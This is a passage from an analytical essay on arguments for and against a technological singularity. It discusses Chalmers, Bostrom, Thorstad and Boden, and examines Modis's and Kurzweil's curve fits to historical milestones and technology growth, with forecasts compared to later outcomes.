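Fisher and Severini also mention the frame problem, which does concern performance. It arose in early AI programs that stored knowledge as logical statements. When such a program moves a red block, it has to work out that the block's position has changed but its colour and the colour of the walls have not. If programmers had to write down every fact that each action leaves unchanged, a program with 100 actions and 1,000 facts might need close to 100,000 extra statements. Logicians later found compact ways to state that things stay the same unless something changes them.

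Philosophers were more interested in a broader version of the problem, which is how a system can tell what is relevant without first examining everything. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with robots that try to rescue a battery from a room containing a bomb. The first robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery without considering that the bomb is on it too. Its designers build a second robot, designed to work out all the consequences of its actions. The bomb explodes after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls and has begun a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. A third robot, designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, spends its time listing the ones to ignore.

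If no machine could solve this broader problem, machines would be unreliable wherever nobody had told them in advance what mattered, which would be a strong reason to doubt AGI. But the difficulty is clearest for systems that reason from explicit statements, and nobody has shown that it is unsolvable for every possible machine. Systems that learn from examples can learn what tends to matter without being given a list, and AI agents in 2026 finish long software projects in which most of the information is irrelevant. These agents still misjudge what is relevant, as people do.

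### What an intelligence explosion needs

Chalmers, unlike Searle, thinks a system that copies the computational structure of a brain would also copy its mental life. But his argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on this, because he measures intelligence there entirely by behaviour. Machines that produced apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

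Chalmers also shows that the argument does not need a general notion of intelligence, which some critics reject. It requires only a capacity G, such as programming ability, that helps a system create other systems with more of it. Let G(x) be the level of G that a system x has, and G′(x) the highest level it can give to a system it creates. Chalmers calls G self-amplifying if people can create a system with more of it than they have, and if G′ rises at least in proportion to G along the chain of machines that follows.

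Suppose the first machine has δ times the programming ability of its human designers. After n generations, the machines' ability is at least δⁿ times the human level. If δ is 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. Capacities that people care about for other reasons, such as the ability to do science, will grow too if high enough levels of G lead to increases in them. Chalmers thinks this link is more plausible for science than for happiness.

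Someone could accept everything Searle and McGinn say about the mind and still accept this argument. Its weak point is that it requires the ability to build better machines to keep rising in proportion. That is a claim about growth, so the choice of curve matters again.

### Boden's practical doubts

Boden devotes the last chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Very Short Introduction* (2018) to the singularity. According to Fisher and Severini, most of it is about obstacles to AGI that believers have failed to understand.

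She had already summarised her doubts in an interview, Oxford University Press' *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness* (2016). She accepts that AI could in principle equal human intelligence and probably surpass it, because there is "nothing magical about the mind/brain". In practice she thinks it probably won't, because the project is too difficult and expensive. She expects computing power to increase enormously, but thinks human-level AI would also require a complete theoretical understanding of human psychology. At the time, she saw many narrow computer intelligences and few researchers still trying to build a single, integrated one.

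That description of the field is out of date, since the leading AI companies now pursue general systems openly. Her point about theory is more important, if true, because hardware trends would then be little help in predicting when AGI might arrive. Chalmers partly agrees with her. In 2010 he thought software was a bigger obstacle than hardware, and he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. They mainly disagree about whether people have to understand intelligence before they can produce it. Chalmers pointed out that evolution had produced human intelligence without understanding anything, and he thought people might do the same through machine learning or artificial evolution.

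Boden's "probably won't" is a long-term forecast. It gives no date or growth curve, but it covers the whole future of AI, so it fits poorly with her general distrust of long-range prediction. She is more cautious about consciousness. She argues that because nobody understands how experience arises in people, nobody can say whether it could arise in computers. Searle is much more confident that running a program could never be enough to produce consciousness.

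### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general reason to distrust long-range forecasts. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it is strongly influenced by the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict scientifically. Anyone who could fully describe a discovery of 2040 today would already have made it. Popper thought that calculating machines could not predict their own future results either.

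This is a strong argument against predicting what people will discover, but a weaker one against predicting how much they will discover. Nobody in 1970 could have described the chips of 2000 in detail without designing them, but people could predict that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, and it did. Popper himself allowed that economists and others could make some social predictions. But whether a technological trend continues depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet, and longer forecasts depend on more of them.

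Popper also warned against treating a trend as a law, because a trend, unlike a law of nature, lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it. His example was population growth, a trend that might persist for thousands of years and then change within a decade. The warning applies equally to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and to treating the S-curve as a law of nature. It counts heavily against a strong transformationalist's certainty, but much less against a forecaster who gives probabilities. Snooks, though a weak skeptic, also uses Popper's criticism, accusing Kurzweil of "historicism", Popper's term for the belief that history follows laws that people can use to predict its course.

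### Whether the concept means anything

Another argument, a trilemma, is that people would do better to drop the concept of a singularity whether the word has a literal meaning, a metaphorical meaning or none. Taken literally, a singularity is a point at which a formula goes to infinity. Physicists usually treat such infinities, including the one at the centre of a black hole, as signs that a theory is incomplete, so nobody should expect to observe one in technology. Taken metaphorically, the singularity is a radical transformation that people infer from accelerating trends. But an S-curve fits the same trends, so the data cannot establish that the acceleration will last, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. If the word has no meaning, the claim that a singularity is near has none either.

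The objection to the literal reading does little damage to Kurzweil, because his growth rates remain finite. The metaphorical reading matters more, but the objection to it is a weak skeptic's, since anyone who objects that an S-curve fits the data equally well accepts that fitting curves to the data is worth doing. The data don't establish the S-curve either, because other curves fit them too. A critic who replies that all growth in nature is logistic is treating a trend as a law, which Popper warned against.

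Dropping the word would also leave most of the questions in place. People could still ask when machines will do most jobs as well as humans, and their answers could turn out right or wrong.

### Acting without a forecast

People who have to make decisions with long-term effects cannot refuse to forecast. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million if AI transformed the economy within 30 years. On average, it is worth paying for if the chance of that happening is above 1 percent. A government that declines to estimate the chance, and so does not pay, makes the same choice as one that is confident the chance is lower. Chalmers argues that even a small chance of a singularity is a good reason to think about what forms it might take and whether people could influence them.

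A strong skeptic can reply that attention is limited. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a panel of AI researchers who complained that people focused on radical long-term outcomes and overlooked nearer opportunities and problems. He adds that if the danger is distant, later generations may be better able to handle it because they will know more and have more money. These are sensible reasons to put other problems first, but they depend on expecting the danger to be distant or unlikely.

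Decision-makers need some expectation about the future, but a curve fitted to the distant past may not be a good source for it. They could rely on short-term trends, or choose measures that would be useful in many different futures, though even that requires judging which futures are worth preparing for.

### Thorstad's criticism of the growth assumptions

Thorstad uses neither of the strong skeptics' claims. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, and he doesn't say that a singularity is physically impossible. But he doubts that self-improving machines would then keep accelerating until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues as a weak skeptic does, by taking the history of computing as evidence and disputing the growth rate others infer from it, though he doesn't fit a curve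 of his own.

He gives five reasons, including the following four. Such growth would be so unusual that it requires very strong evidence. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Physical limits constrain progress, since the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Bottlenecks can slow the whole process even if most of it speeds up. If nine tenths of a program's running time disappeared, for example, the program would run only ten times faster.

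His remaining reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites research by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks.

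How much this shows depends on the scale of measurement. In the Elo system used to rate chess players, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers recognised that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails.

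Thorstad also examines the evidence for Chalmers's assumption that the ability to design intelligent machines rises in proportion to intelligence. Chalmers compares the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person, and suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability separated someone who could design a computer from someone who would design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it cannot show that the proportion would hold through many generations of machines.

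Bostrom offers a more detailed model, in which

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the intelligence of a system, O is the design effort that goes into improving it, and R, which he calls recalcitrance, is the effort needed per unit of improvement. He supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort, roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. This requires R to be proportional to 1/I. Once the system does its own design work, O rises in proportion to I. Intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to I², which is hyperbolic growth. In Bostrom's example, which also includes some outside effort, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and reaches infinity after 18 months.

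Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant, because the research needed for each doubling rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. On its own, this objection is weaker than it looks, because at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors rose about three-million-fold over the same period, so the effort per additional transistor still fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, growth in Bostrom's model would still be hyperbolic. But if each doubling of transistors adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, the effort per unit of intelligence rose eighteenfold, and the model no longer gives even exponential growth. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends much more on how intelligence is related to computing power than on the rise in research effort.

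## Lists of milestones in cosmic and human history

Around the turn of the century, Modis collected lists of the most important events since the Big Bang and fitted two curves to them. One curve led to infinite change in the early 2020s, and the other to a slowdown lasting thousands of years. Modis preferred the slowdown, but Kurzweil used the same events to argue that change is accelerating towards the Singularity. Some of the dates in Modis's two forecasts have now passed, so anyone can compare them with what happened.

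### From thirteen lists to 28 milestones

Modis, a physicist who founded a forecasting consultancy, began with 20 events that he and some colleagues had brainstormed. Critics objected that the choice might be biased, so Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, turned to lists made by other people. These included the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which fits the history of the universe into one year and contains 47 events, and shorter lists from the American Museum of Natural History, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and others. The biochemist Paul Boyer, a Nobel laureate, sent him a list without dates, and Modis supplied them. He added a thirteenth list of his own, partly because the others had so little on the twentieth century.

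The lists contained 302 dates. Modis sorted them into time buckets that get wider further back in time, and found that they formed clusters. He called the peak of each cluster a "canonical" milestone. There are 28. The first is the Big Bang, and the last, which he dated to 1995, is the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. The four before the last are the Renaissance, the Industrial Revolution, modern physics (with radio, cars and aeroplanes), and a mid-twentieth-century cluster of nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor.

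Modis chose the buckets after looking at the data, so that each would hold one cluster. But buckets that get narrower towards the present will produce milestones that get closer together, as long as no bucket is empty. The method therefore creates some of the crowding, though not all of it, since 11 of Sagan's 47 events already fall within the last 5,000 years.

A more serious problem is that the clusters for the last hundred years have only one entry each, so they come essentially from Modis's own list. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) acknowledged this and other weaknesses. He called his own entries guesses, said the other lists had heavily influenced them, and noted that one source was an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class.

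### How a gap becomes an amount of change

To fit a curve, Modis needed a number for each milestone. Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next milestone. The idea is that an event is more important if it changes more, or if its effects last longer before something else overtakes them. He then assumed that all 28 milestones are equally important, on the grounds that events at the very top of everyone's list must be roughly comparable. If importance is the same for all of them, and the unit is chosen so that it equals 1, then

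change = 1 / (years until the next milestone)

The mid-century cluster came 45 years before the Internet, so its value is 1/45, or about 0.022. The Internet had no such value in 2002, because nobody knew when the next milestone would come.

This formula uses only an event's date and the date of the next one. In Modis's list, 125,000 years separate the domestication of fire from the next milestone, so by this formula fire caused 1/2,800 as much change as nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor. Someone who thinks fire was more important than the transistor will not accept that figure, and the data can't settle the disagreement, because the formula assumes that the milestones are equally important.

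### Two curves through the same points

Modis plotted these values against the number of the milestone, from 1 to 27, because no ordinary curve could fit billions of nearly empty years followed by a few crowded centuries. He then fitted an exponential and a bell-shaped curve. The bell is the growth rate of a logistic curve: it rises while the S-curve steepens, peaks at the inflection point and falls afterwards. Its formula is

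change = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(n − n₀))) · (1 + e^(α(n − n₀)))]

where n is the milestone number, n₀ is the position of the peak, α sets the steepness and M is the total change there will ever be. Modis found a peak at n₀ = 27.89, just before the Internet, which he translated into a date of about 1990.

The same rule converts a forecast value back into a date. The logistic fit gives milestone 29 a date of 2033 and a value of 0.0223. Since 1/0.0223 is about 45, milestone 30 should follow 45 years later, in 2078. Milestone 30 has a value of 0.0146, so milestone 31 should follow 68 years after that, in 2146. The exponential fit gives milestone 29 a date of 2009 and a value of 0.154, so milestone 30 should follow six and a half years later.

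| Milestone | Date on the logistic fit | Years until the next | Date on the exponential fit | Years until the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 45 | 2009 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 2078 | 68 | 2015 | 3.1 |
| 31 | 2146 | 124 | 2018 | 1.5 |
| 32 | 2270 | 245 | 2020 | 0.7 |
| 33 | 2515 | about 500 | 2021 | 0.3 |

These dates are from the 2012 chapter. The 2002 paper has 2038, 2083 and 2152 for the first three logistic milestones, because in that paper Modis counted from 2000 instead of 1995, the date of milestone 28.

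On the exponential fit, each gap is a little less than half the one before, so infinitely many gaps add up to only about 25 years. Modis calculated that a new milestone would arrive every six days by 2022, and that infinite change would occur less than a year later. The curve is exponential when plotted against milestone number but hyperbolic when plotted against calendar time, so it reaches infinity, which Kurzweil's own law never does. The curve that Modis compared with his own is therefore more extreme than the one Kurzweil defends.

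The early part of the bell curve is almost exactly exponential, so the exponential and logistic fits nearly coincide for the first 26 milestones. With Modis's fitted constants, both curves give a gap of about 61 years between modern physics and the mid-century cluster, compared with 50 in his list. The fits diverge at the next gap, between the mid-century cluster and the Internet, where the exponential gives 29 years and the logistic 42, compared with 45 in his list.

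The evidence for a slowdown is thus mostly one 45-year gap between two milestones on Modis's own list. A list by Kurzweil includes the personal computer and puts the World Wide Web only 14 years after it. If Modis had counted the personal computer, the gap would have split in two, and most of the evidence for a slowdown would have disappeared.

Modis reported a confidence level of 70 percent for the logistic fit and 30 percent for the exponential. Each figure is the chance that random errors alone would produce a mismatch at least as large as the one he found, if that curve were the true one. The figures are therefore not the odds that each curve is correct, and 30 percent is an acceptable fit.

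A direct comparison favors the logistic. Its chi-square, which measures total mismatch relative to the error bars, is 20.2, compared with 28.3 for the exponential. A drop of 8 from adding one constant would normally be strong evidence, but that depends on the error bars being reliable. Modis says he arbitrarily assigned an average error to clusters with a single entry, including those of the last hundred years.

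He also tried his method on 13 "critical transitions" chosen by another author, Richard Coren, and got a peak around 1860. He considered this exceptionally good agreement with 1990, though he added that it must be partly luck. The 130-year difference is tiny on a scale of 15 billion years, but it is far too large for predicting whether the next milestone will come in 2009 or 2033.

### Kurzweil's charts

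Kurzweil put the milestones near the start of *The Singularity Is Near*. The first chart, "Countdown to Singularity", shows his own selection of events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. It plots the time until the next event against the number of years before the present, both on logarithmic scales, and the points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had already objected to charts of this kind in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (Lanier, 2000), asking whether Kurzweil was choosing points that fitted the curves he wanted. He wrote that a pessimist could start with Sputnik, continue with Apollo and the space shuttle, end with the failed Mars missions of the time, and conclude that space exploration was winding down.

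Kurzweil's book responds to this. He plotted fifteen lists from different sources together and got the same trend with more scatter, then plotted the 28 canonical milestones, crediting Modis, and got it again. This is a good reply to the charge that he picked convenient events himself, but a weaker one to the worry that everyone who makes such a list has the same bias. The fifteen lists are also less independent than they look, since two of them are by Modis.

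Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before his book came out. In *The Singularity*, a post for the *Washington Monthly*, Kevin Drum (2005) extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart by then. Drum agreed with most of Kurzweil's argument and wanted to know what had gone wrong.

Kurzweil answered by email that nobody can validly extend such a chart. On a logarithmic time axis, equal steps lead from 100 years ago to 10 years ago, to one year ago, to about five weeks ago, so the axis never reaches the present, let alone the future. The gaps on the chart shrink roughly in proportion to the time remaining, so extending the line will always make them vanish at whatever date its maker has chosen as the present. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and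 said the charts showed only that evolution had accelerated in the past. He argued that extending a trend requires an ordinary time axis and a reason to believe that growth will not run into a limit. He pointed to another chart in his book, which shows how long new communication technologies took to reach mass use.

He is right about the axis, and he said so four years before the first date in Modis's exponential forecast, so it can't be an excuse for a failed prediction. But his defence seems inconsistent with the title "Countdown to Singularity", which implies that the chart can be extended into the future. It also makes the charts much less useful to him. If they show only past acceleration, they give no date for the Singularity and don't rule out an S-curve, whose first half also accelerates.

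Kurzweil replied to Modis in a commentary printed with Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, accusing him of attacking a straw man. Kurzweil wrote that his law covers the price-performance and capacity of information technologies, and that it already allows for S-curves in single technologies. He considered most of Modis's examples of growth that had stopped, such as car accidents and AIDS cases, irrelevant. The commentary does not discuss the milestones. But if population and economic output are irrelevant because they are not information technologies, it is hard to see why agriculture and the wheel should count in Kurzweil's favour.

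Vinge added a short comment. He defines the singularity by superhuman intelligence, so he is concerned with how much computation and what software such intelligence requires. On this definition, neither of Modis's curves could show whether the singularity will happen.

### What happened on the forecast dates

In his 2012 chapter, Modis wrote that the milestone the exponential fit predicted for 2009 had not come, since nobody could name an obvious candidate. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, Modis (2020) counted three missing milestones. All five milestones in the table were overdue by the time of *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis 2024, first published in a journal in 2022). He wrote that the previous 25 years had brought many small advances but nothing like the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

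This is strong evidence against the exponential fit, since even a critic who counts the smartphone as a milestone would struggle to find five such events between 2009 and 2021. It is much weaker evidence against Kurzweil, who expected the Singularity in 2045 and had already rejected this way of extending the data.

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone of the same rank as the Internet and dates it to 2023. He deserves credit for the choice of event, because his 2020 update had already suggested that the next milestone could be a cluster including AI. But he had expected it around 2033, based on the logistic fit, so it came ten years early. The exponential fit had put it in 2009, 14 years before it came.

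The logistic fit was closer, but its ten-year error understates its failure. The bell-shaped curve of 2002 peaks at about 0.0266, which corresponds to a gap of 38 years, the shortest the curve allows. The actual gap between the Internet and AI was 28 years, so by Modis's own measure change kept accelerating after 1990, when it should have begun to slow according to the curve.

The early arrival of AI also raised the amount of change attributed to the Internet. In 2002, Modis forecast this amount as 0.0265 (1/38). It is now about 0.036 (1/28), a third higher, though nothing about the Internet itself explains the increase.

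### Whether the new curve could have failed

For his 2025 paper, Modis left out everything before the domestication of fire and reduced the list to 14 milestones, the last of which is AI. He kept the lists by Sagan and Boyer and the one he had made with a colleague, and added 25 milestones that he got from ChatGPT and edited. He also wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates. Two laureates and two other scientists each suggested one or two additions to a list he had shown them. The resulting list is less independent of Modis than the thirteen lists of 2002 were.

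Modis then fitted the bell-shaped curve again, and it matched the data closely. The new fit puts the next milestone between 2050 and 2052, and the one after that between 2085 and 2092. He considers these results largely compatible with the old ones, since the bell has the same width. But the peak is over 40 percent higher and comes later. In the 2002 fit it lay just before the Internet, at about 1990. In the new fit it lies three quarters of the way from the Internet to AI, which by the same reckoning is about 2016. In both papers, Modis concluded that humanity was living at or very near the moment of greatest change.

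A refitted curve of this kind could hardly have failed to match the data. Modis notes that the milestones before the Renaissance barely affect the position of the peak, so the curve, which has three adjustable constants, is determined mostly by the other six milestones and the five gaps between them. If AI had arrived in 2009, he could have fitted a bell with a higher and later peak. A bell whose peak is far in the future is practically an exponential, so it can always match the data about as well as an exponential does. To learn whether the slowdown is real, one has to fit both curves and compare them. Modis did this in 2002, but in 2025 he fitted only the bell.

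The date of the last milestone also matters a great deal. Modis's full name for it is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", and he says he dates events by when society began to feel their effects. Under that rule, AI might well date to 2023, but social media had hundreds of millions of users long before then. If he had dated the cluster to 2010, the gap after the Internet would have been 15 years, very close to the exponential forecast.

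The data do contain some evidence of a slowdown, which Modis (2026) points to in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*. In his new list, the gap between milestones shrank by an average of 60 percent at each step from the domestication of fire to the Industrial Revolution. The gaps have since shrunk more slowly, with the last three at 46, 46 and 28 years. But the 28-year gap is still the shortest on record, and the forecast for the next one is about the same, at 27 to 29 years. On Modis's own curve, a gap clearly longer than the last one will not appear until the late 2080s.

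The new curve could be tested earlier, in the 2030s. It allows no gap shorter than about 26 years, so another milestone as important as AI in that decade would contradict it, just as AI contradicted the old curve. The test would be fair only if people agreed beforehand on what counts as such a milestone. Modis suggests a cluster of achievements in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, which is broad enough to fit almost any decade. In the 2022 article he proposed teleportation or the creation of life for 2078, and also mentioned the two future milestones on Boyer's list, in which people devastate the environment and then disappear.

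Modis has become more cautious. In 2012 he wrote that the singularity could not happen. In the 2026 paper he calls the milestones a "heuristic indicator" and says it is an open question whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

### Whether recent events only seem more crowded

Both men assume that milestones really have come closer together, but at the end of his 2012 chapter Modis asked whether this might be an illusion. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anybody in a thousand years would know what Facebook or the Internet was. People remember recent events better than distant ones, and he thought this alone could explain the exponential pattern. According to his 2025 paper, the book's editor objected vehemently to this passage.

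A simple calculation shows that he could be right. Suppose great events happen at a steady rate, but an event's chance of appearing on a list is inversely proportional to its age. An event from 300 years ago is then half as likely to appear as one from 150 years ago. But the period from 200 to 400 years ago is twice as long as that from 100 to 200 years ago, so each contributes the same number of events to the list. So does the period from 400 to 800 years ago, and so on. On Kurzweil's logarithmic chart, these events would on average lie along a straight line towards the present, even though the rate of events had not changed.

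In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the writer Kevin Kelly made the related argument that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn Kurzweil's chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800. This is wrong for Modis's events. The last gap Franklin could have known is the 316 years between the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution, which Modis dated to 1777. If each later gap were half as long as the one before, the later gaps would total another 316 years, putting the singularity in about 2093. Kelly is right only if Franklin would have filled his list with events of his own time that later list-makers left out. Old lists could show whether people did this. If the events in lists from 1800 cluster near 1800, memory is at least part of the explanation.

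Lanier recalls something similar from his childhood. He writes that in the late 1960s one could have plotted American independence, the Civil War, women's suffrage, the civil rights struggle and the movements that followed, and seen moral progress accelerating towards a singularity in about 1969. He says people were depressed when it did not arrive.

Better memory of recent events can't explain all of the apparent acceleration in these lists. There was no industrial revolution 50,000 years ago, and technological change has clearly sped up since then. But Modis and Kurzweil disagree about the shape of the curve in the last few centuries, where the effect of memory is much harder to rule out.

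In his 2025 paper, Modis grants that the objection has some truth but gives two answers. First, if one selects only a handful of supremely important events from 700,000 years, their importance should last. Second, his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones from the Renaissance onwards, so an event would have to be both supremely important and forgotten within about 500 years to undermine them. He thinks it equally unlikely that people have overlooked a recent milestone, because they recognised the importance of the Internet and AI at once.

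These answers deal with forgotten events, but how people group events may matter more. Modis's Renaissance milestone combines the printing press, gunpowder, the voyages to the Americas and the work of Galileo and Kepler, which span more than a century, but he divides the period since 1900 into four milestones. A historian in 2500 might well treat the transistor, the Internet and AI as stages of a single invention. If Modis's last three milestones were merged and dated to their average, about 1989, the merged milestone would come 86 years after modern physics, which came 103 years after the Industrial Revolution. Those gaps would show very little recent acceleration to support Kurzweil and no sign of a peak to support Modis.

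## Growth curves of single technologies

Data on single technologies avoid the main difficulty with lists of milestones, because counting the transistors on a chip does not require deciding how important transistors are. Kurzweil and Modis accept much of the same data here too, and they agree that the growth of any one technology eventually levels off, but they disagree about what happens when new technologies keep replacing old ones. Both have made forecasts precise enough to check.

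### Successive S-curves

Moore's law dates from 1965, when Gordon Moore put the doubling time at one year. In 1975 he lengthened it to two years. The law describes the integrated circuit, which is only the fifth technology in the series Kurzweil (2001) laid out in *One Half of an Argument*. The first four were electromechanical calculators and computers built from relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

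In Kurzweil's account, each of these technologies followed an S-curve. As one approaches its limits, the pressure to find another increases, somebody finds it, and growth continues. When engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes any further without losing the vacuum, they switched to transistors. In 2001 Kurzweil expected flat integrated circuits to reach their limits in 10 to 15 years and three-dimensional circuits to take over. Lanier had pointed out that dinosaurs did not keep getting bigger. Kurzweil replied that a larger animal is not necessarily better off, whereas cheaper computing is always an advantage.

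A succession of S-curves adds up to exponential growth only if later technologies bring gains as large as earlier ones, and as quickly. If each technology improves performance a hundredfold, three in a row improve it a millionfold. But if the first improves it by a factor of 100 and each later factor is the square root of the one before (10, then about 3.2, and so on), the total improvement never exceeds a factor of 10,000, however many technologies follow.

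Modis believes that successions do run out in this way, because a larger S-curve encloses the smaller ones. His examples include the discovery of the stable chemical elements, in four phases over three centuries, and the building of Italy's railways, in three waves. The elements suit his argument because their number is limited by nature, but nobody has a comparable count of the ways to build a computer.

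The speed of travel is closer to the case in dispute. Trains, cars and aeroplanes each raised it, but according to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay on the twentieth anniversary of Kurzweil's book, the fastest means of transport has hardly become faster in the 70 years since passenger jets arrived. Kurzweil accepts that transport is at the top of its S-curve because, he says, communication technology now meets much of the need for it. If so, a succession of technologies can end because people no longer want more of what it provides. Modis expects people to stop wanting more computing power, as they stopped wanting faster cars and thinner pocket calculators. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars each year on computers for AI, so there is little sign of this yet.

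### Evidence that could decide between them

If Kurzweil is right, the percentage growth rate of computing as a whole should stay constant or rise. If computing is instead on an enclosing S-curve, the rate should fall as computing approaches the ceiling. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated the world's total computing capacity in 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that capacity grew 42-fold over the first interval, 81-fold over the second and 130-fold over the third. The doubling time therefore fell from about 16 months to 12, which supports Kurzweil for those two decades. But total capacity also rises when people buy more computers, so these figures are weaker evidence about the technology itself.

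A steady growth rate can't rule out a distant ceiling. If the ceiling were a million times the present level and the level doubled every two years, the inflection point would be 40 years away and the slowdown would be too small to detect today. Kurzweil could then accept that the enclosing curve exists and still be right about everything he expects before 2045.

Transitions from one technology to the next might provide evidence sooner. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis accepts that new S-curves follow old ones but expects periods of slow growth between them. In Kurzweil's account, the pressure to innovate should keep these periods short.

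Kurzweil and Modis also draw opposite conclusions when technologies replace one another faster and faster. Kurzweil thinks each S-curve is steeper than the last, and he treats this as acceleration. In Modis's scheme, the smaller S-curves last longest around the midpoint of the enclosing curve and get shorter on both sides of it, so a run of ever shorter ones means that the enclosing curve is nearing its end. He imagines a worker loading boxes at a computer factory who notices that the product names change three times as often as they used to, and who could conclude from this that the underlying technology is about 87 percent exhausted.

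Modis applied this rule to Microsoft's Windows. Windows XP had gone the longest without a successor, and the next two versions had lasted, or were about to last, little more than half as long. He concluded that Windows would be between 69 and 80 percent exhausted by 2012 and would finish growing by the late 2020s. Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, from 2015 to 2021, longer than XP had. The rule had failed on one of Modis's own examples, but the timing of software releases depends so much on marketing that Windows was never a strong test of either theory.

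### How late an S-curve becomes visible

Let p be the share of the ceiling that an S-curve has reached, r its initial growth rate and t₀ the date of its midpoint. The logistic formula then becomes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Far below the ceiling, this is practically the exponential e^(r(t − t₀)), which equals p / (1 − p). Dividing the exponential by the S-curve gives 1 / (1 − p), so the exponential is higher by

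1 / (1 − p) − 1 = p / (1 − p)

Modis tabulates these values and describes them as fractions of the ceiling, but they are fractions of the S-curve's current height. The last column below assumes a quantity that initially doubles every two years, as transistor counts did.

| Share of the ceiling reached | How far the exponential exceeds the S-curve | Growth still to come | Years until the midpoint |
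|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100-fold | 13.3 |
| 10% | 11% | 10-fold | 6.3 |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7-fold | 5.5 |
| 25% | 33% | 4-fold | 3.2 |
| 50% | 100% | 2-fold | 0 |

Modis thinks most people would notice a gap of 15 percent between the exponential and the S-curve. Someone who notices it has five and a half years left before growth starts to slow in absolute terms. In practice the gap is harder to see, because forecasters don't know the true exponential and have to fit one to the same data, which pulls it towards the S-curve. For the total oil extracted in the United States, Modis found that an exponential fitted about as well as an S-curve until 1951, when the S-curve had reached about 20 percent of its ceiling.

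He also uses the table to argue that no current trend can grow much further. A trend that still looks exponential must be below about 13 percent of its ceiling, he reasons, and one that already has a serious impact on society must be above about 10 percent. That leaves room for seven- to tenfold growth. The 13 percent figure follows from the mathematics, but the 10 percent figure is based on an analogy with tree seedlings, which animals can easily eat or trample. Microchips contradict the 10 percent figure, because personal computers were already changing offices in 1985, when a chip had about 300,000 transistors by Moore's law. The largest processors of 2022 had more than 300,000 times as many.

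The ceiling of an S-curve is also hard to estimate from early data. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Alain Debecker and Modis (1994) fitted some 35,000 curves to simulated data. If the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to within 10 percent, the ceiling was uncertain by less than 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives the confidence as 95 percent. At the halfway point, however, growth has reached its inflection point. For a fit to world population that covered only the first 23 percent of the curve, Modis put the error at up to 75 percent.

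Even these margins are too narrow for a forecaster who doesn't know which type of curve the growth follows. Debecker and Modis generated their data from S-curves, so their results show how accurately one can estimate a ceiling when one is known to exist.

### Modis's forecasts

Modis published the forecasts in the table in his 2012 chapter, though the ones about the internet go back to earlier work.

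| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Internet users, United States | Ceiling of 72% already reached | 94.7% in 2024 |
| Internet users, European Union | Not much above 67% | 94% of people aged 16 to 74 in 2025 |
| Internet users, rest of the world | 33% after ten years | At least 73% in 2026 |
| US economic output | Growth slows progressively from 2013 | Faster growth from 2013 to 2024 than in the previous 11 years |
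| Transistors per processor | Less than eightfold growth, ending by the late 2020s | About thirtyfold growth by 2022 |

The American internet figure comes from the World Bank's *Internet users for the United States* and the European one from Eurostat's *Digital economy and society statistics* (2026). Some 6.3 billion people are online and 2 billion are not, according to IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026). The figure for the rest of the world is a lower bound because it assumes that all of the roughly 800 million people in the United States and the European Union are online, which leaves 5.5 billion users among the other 7.5 billion people. Modis expected a lack of infrastructure and education to hold poorer countries back. Only 32 percent of people in low-income countries use the internet, but most people outside the West do not live in those countries.

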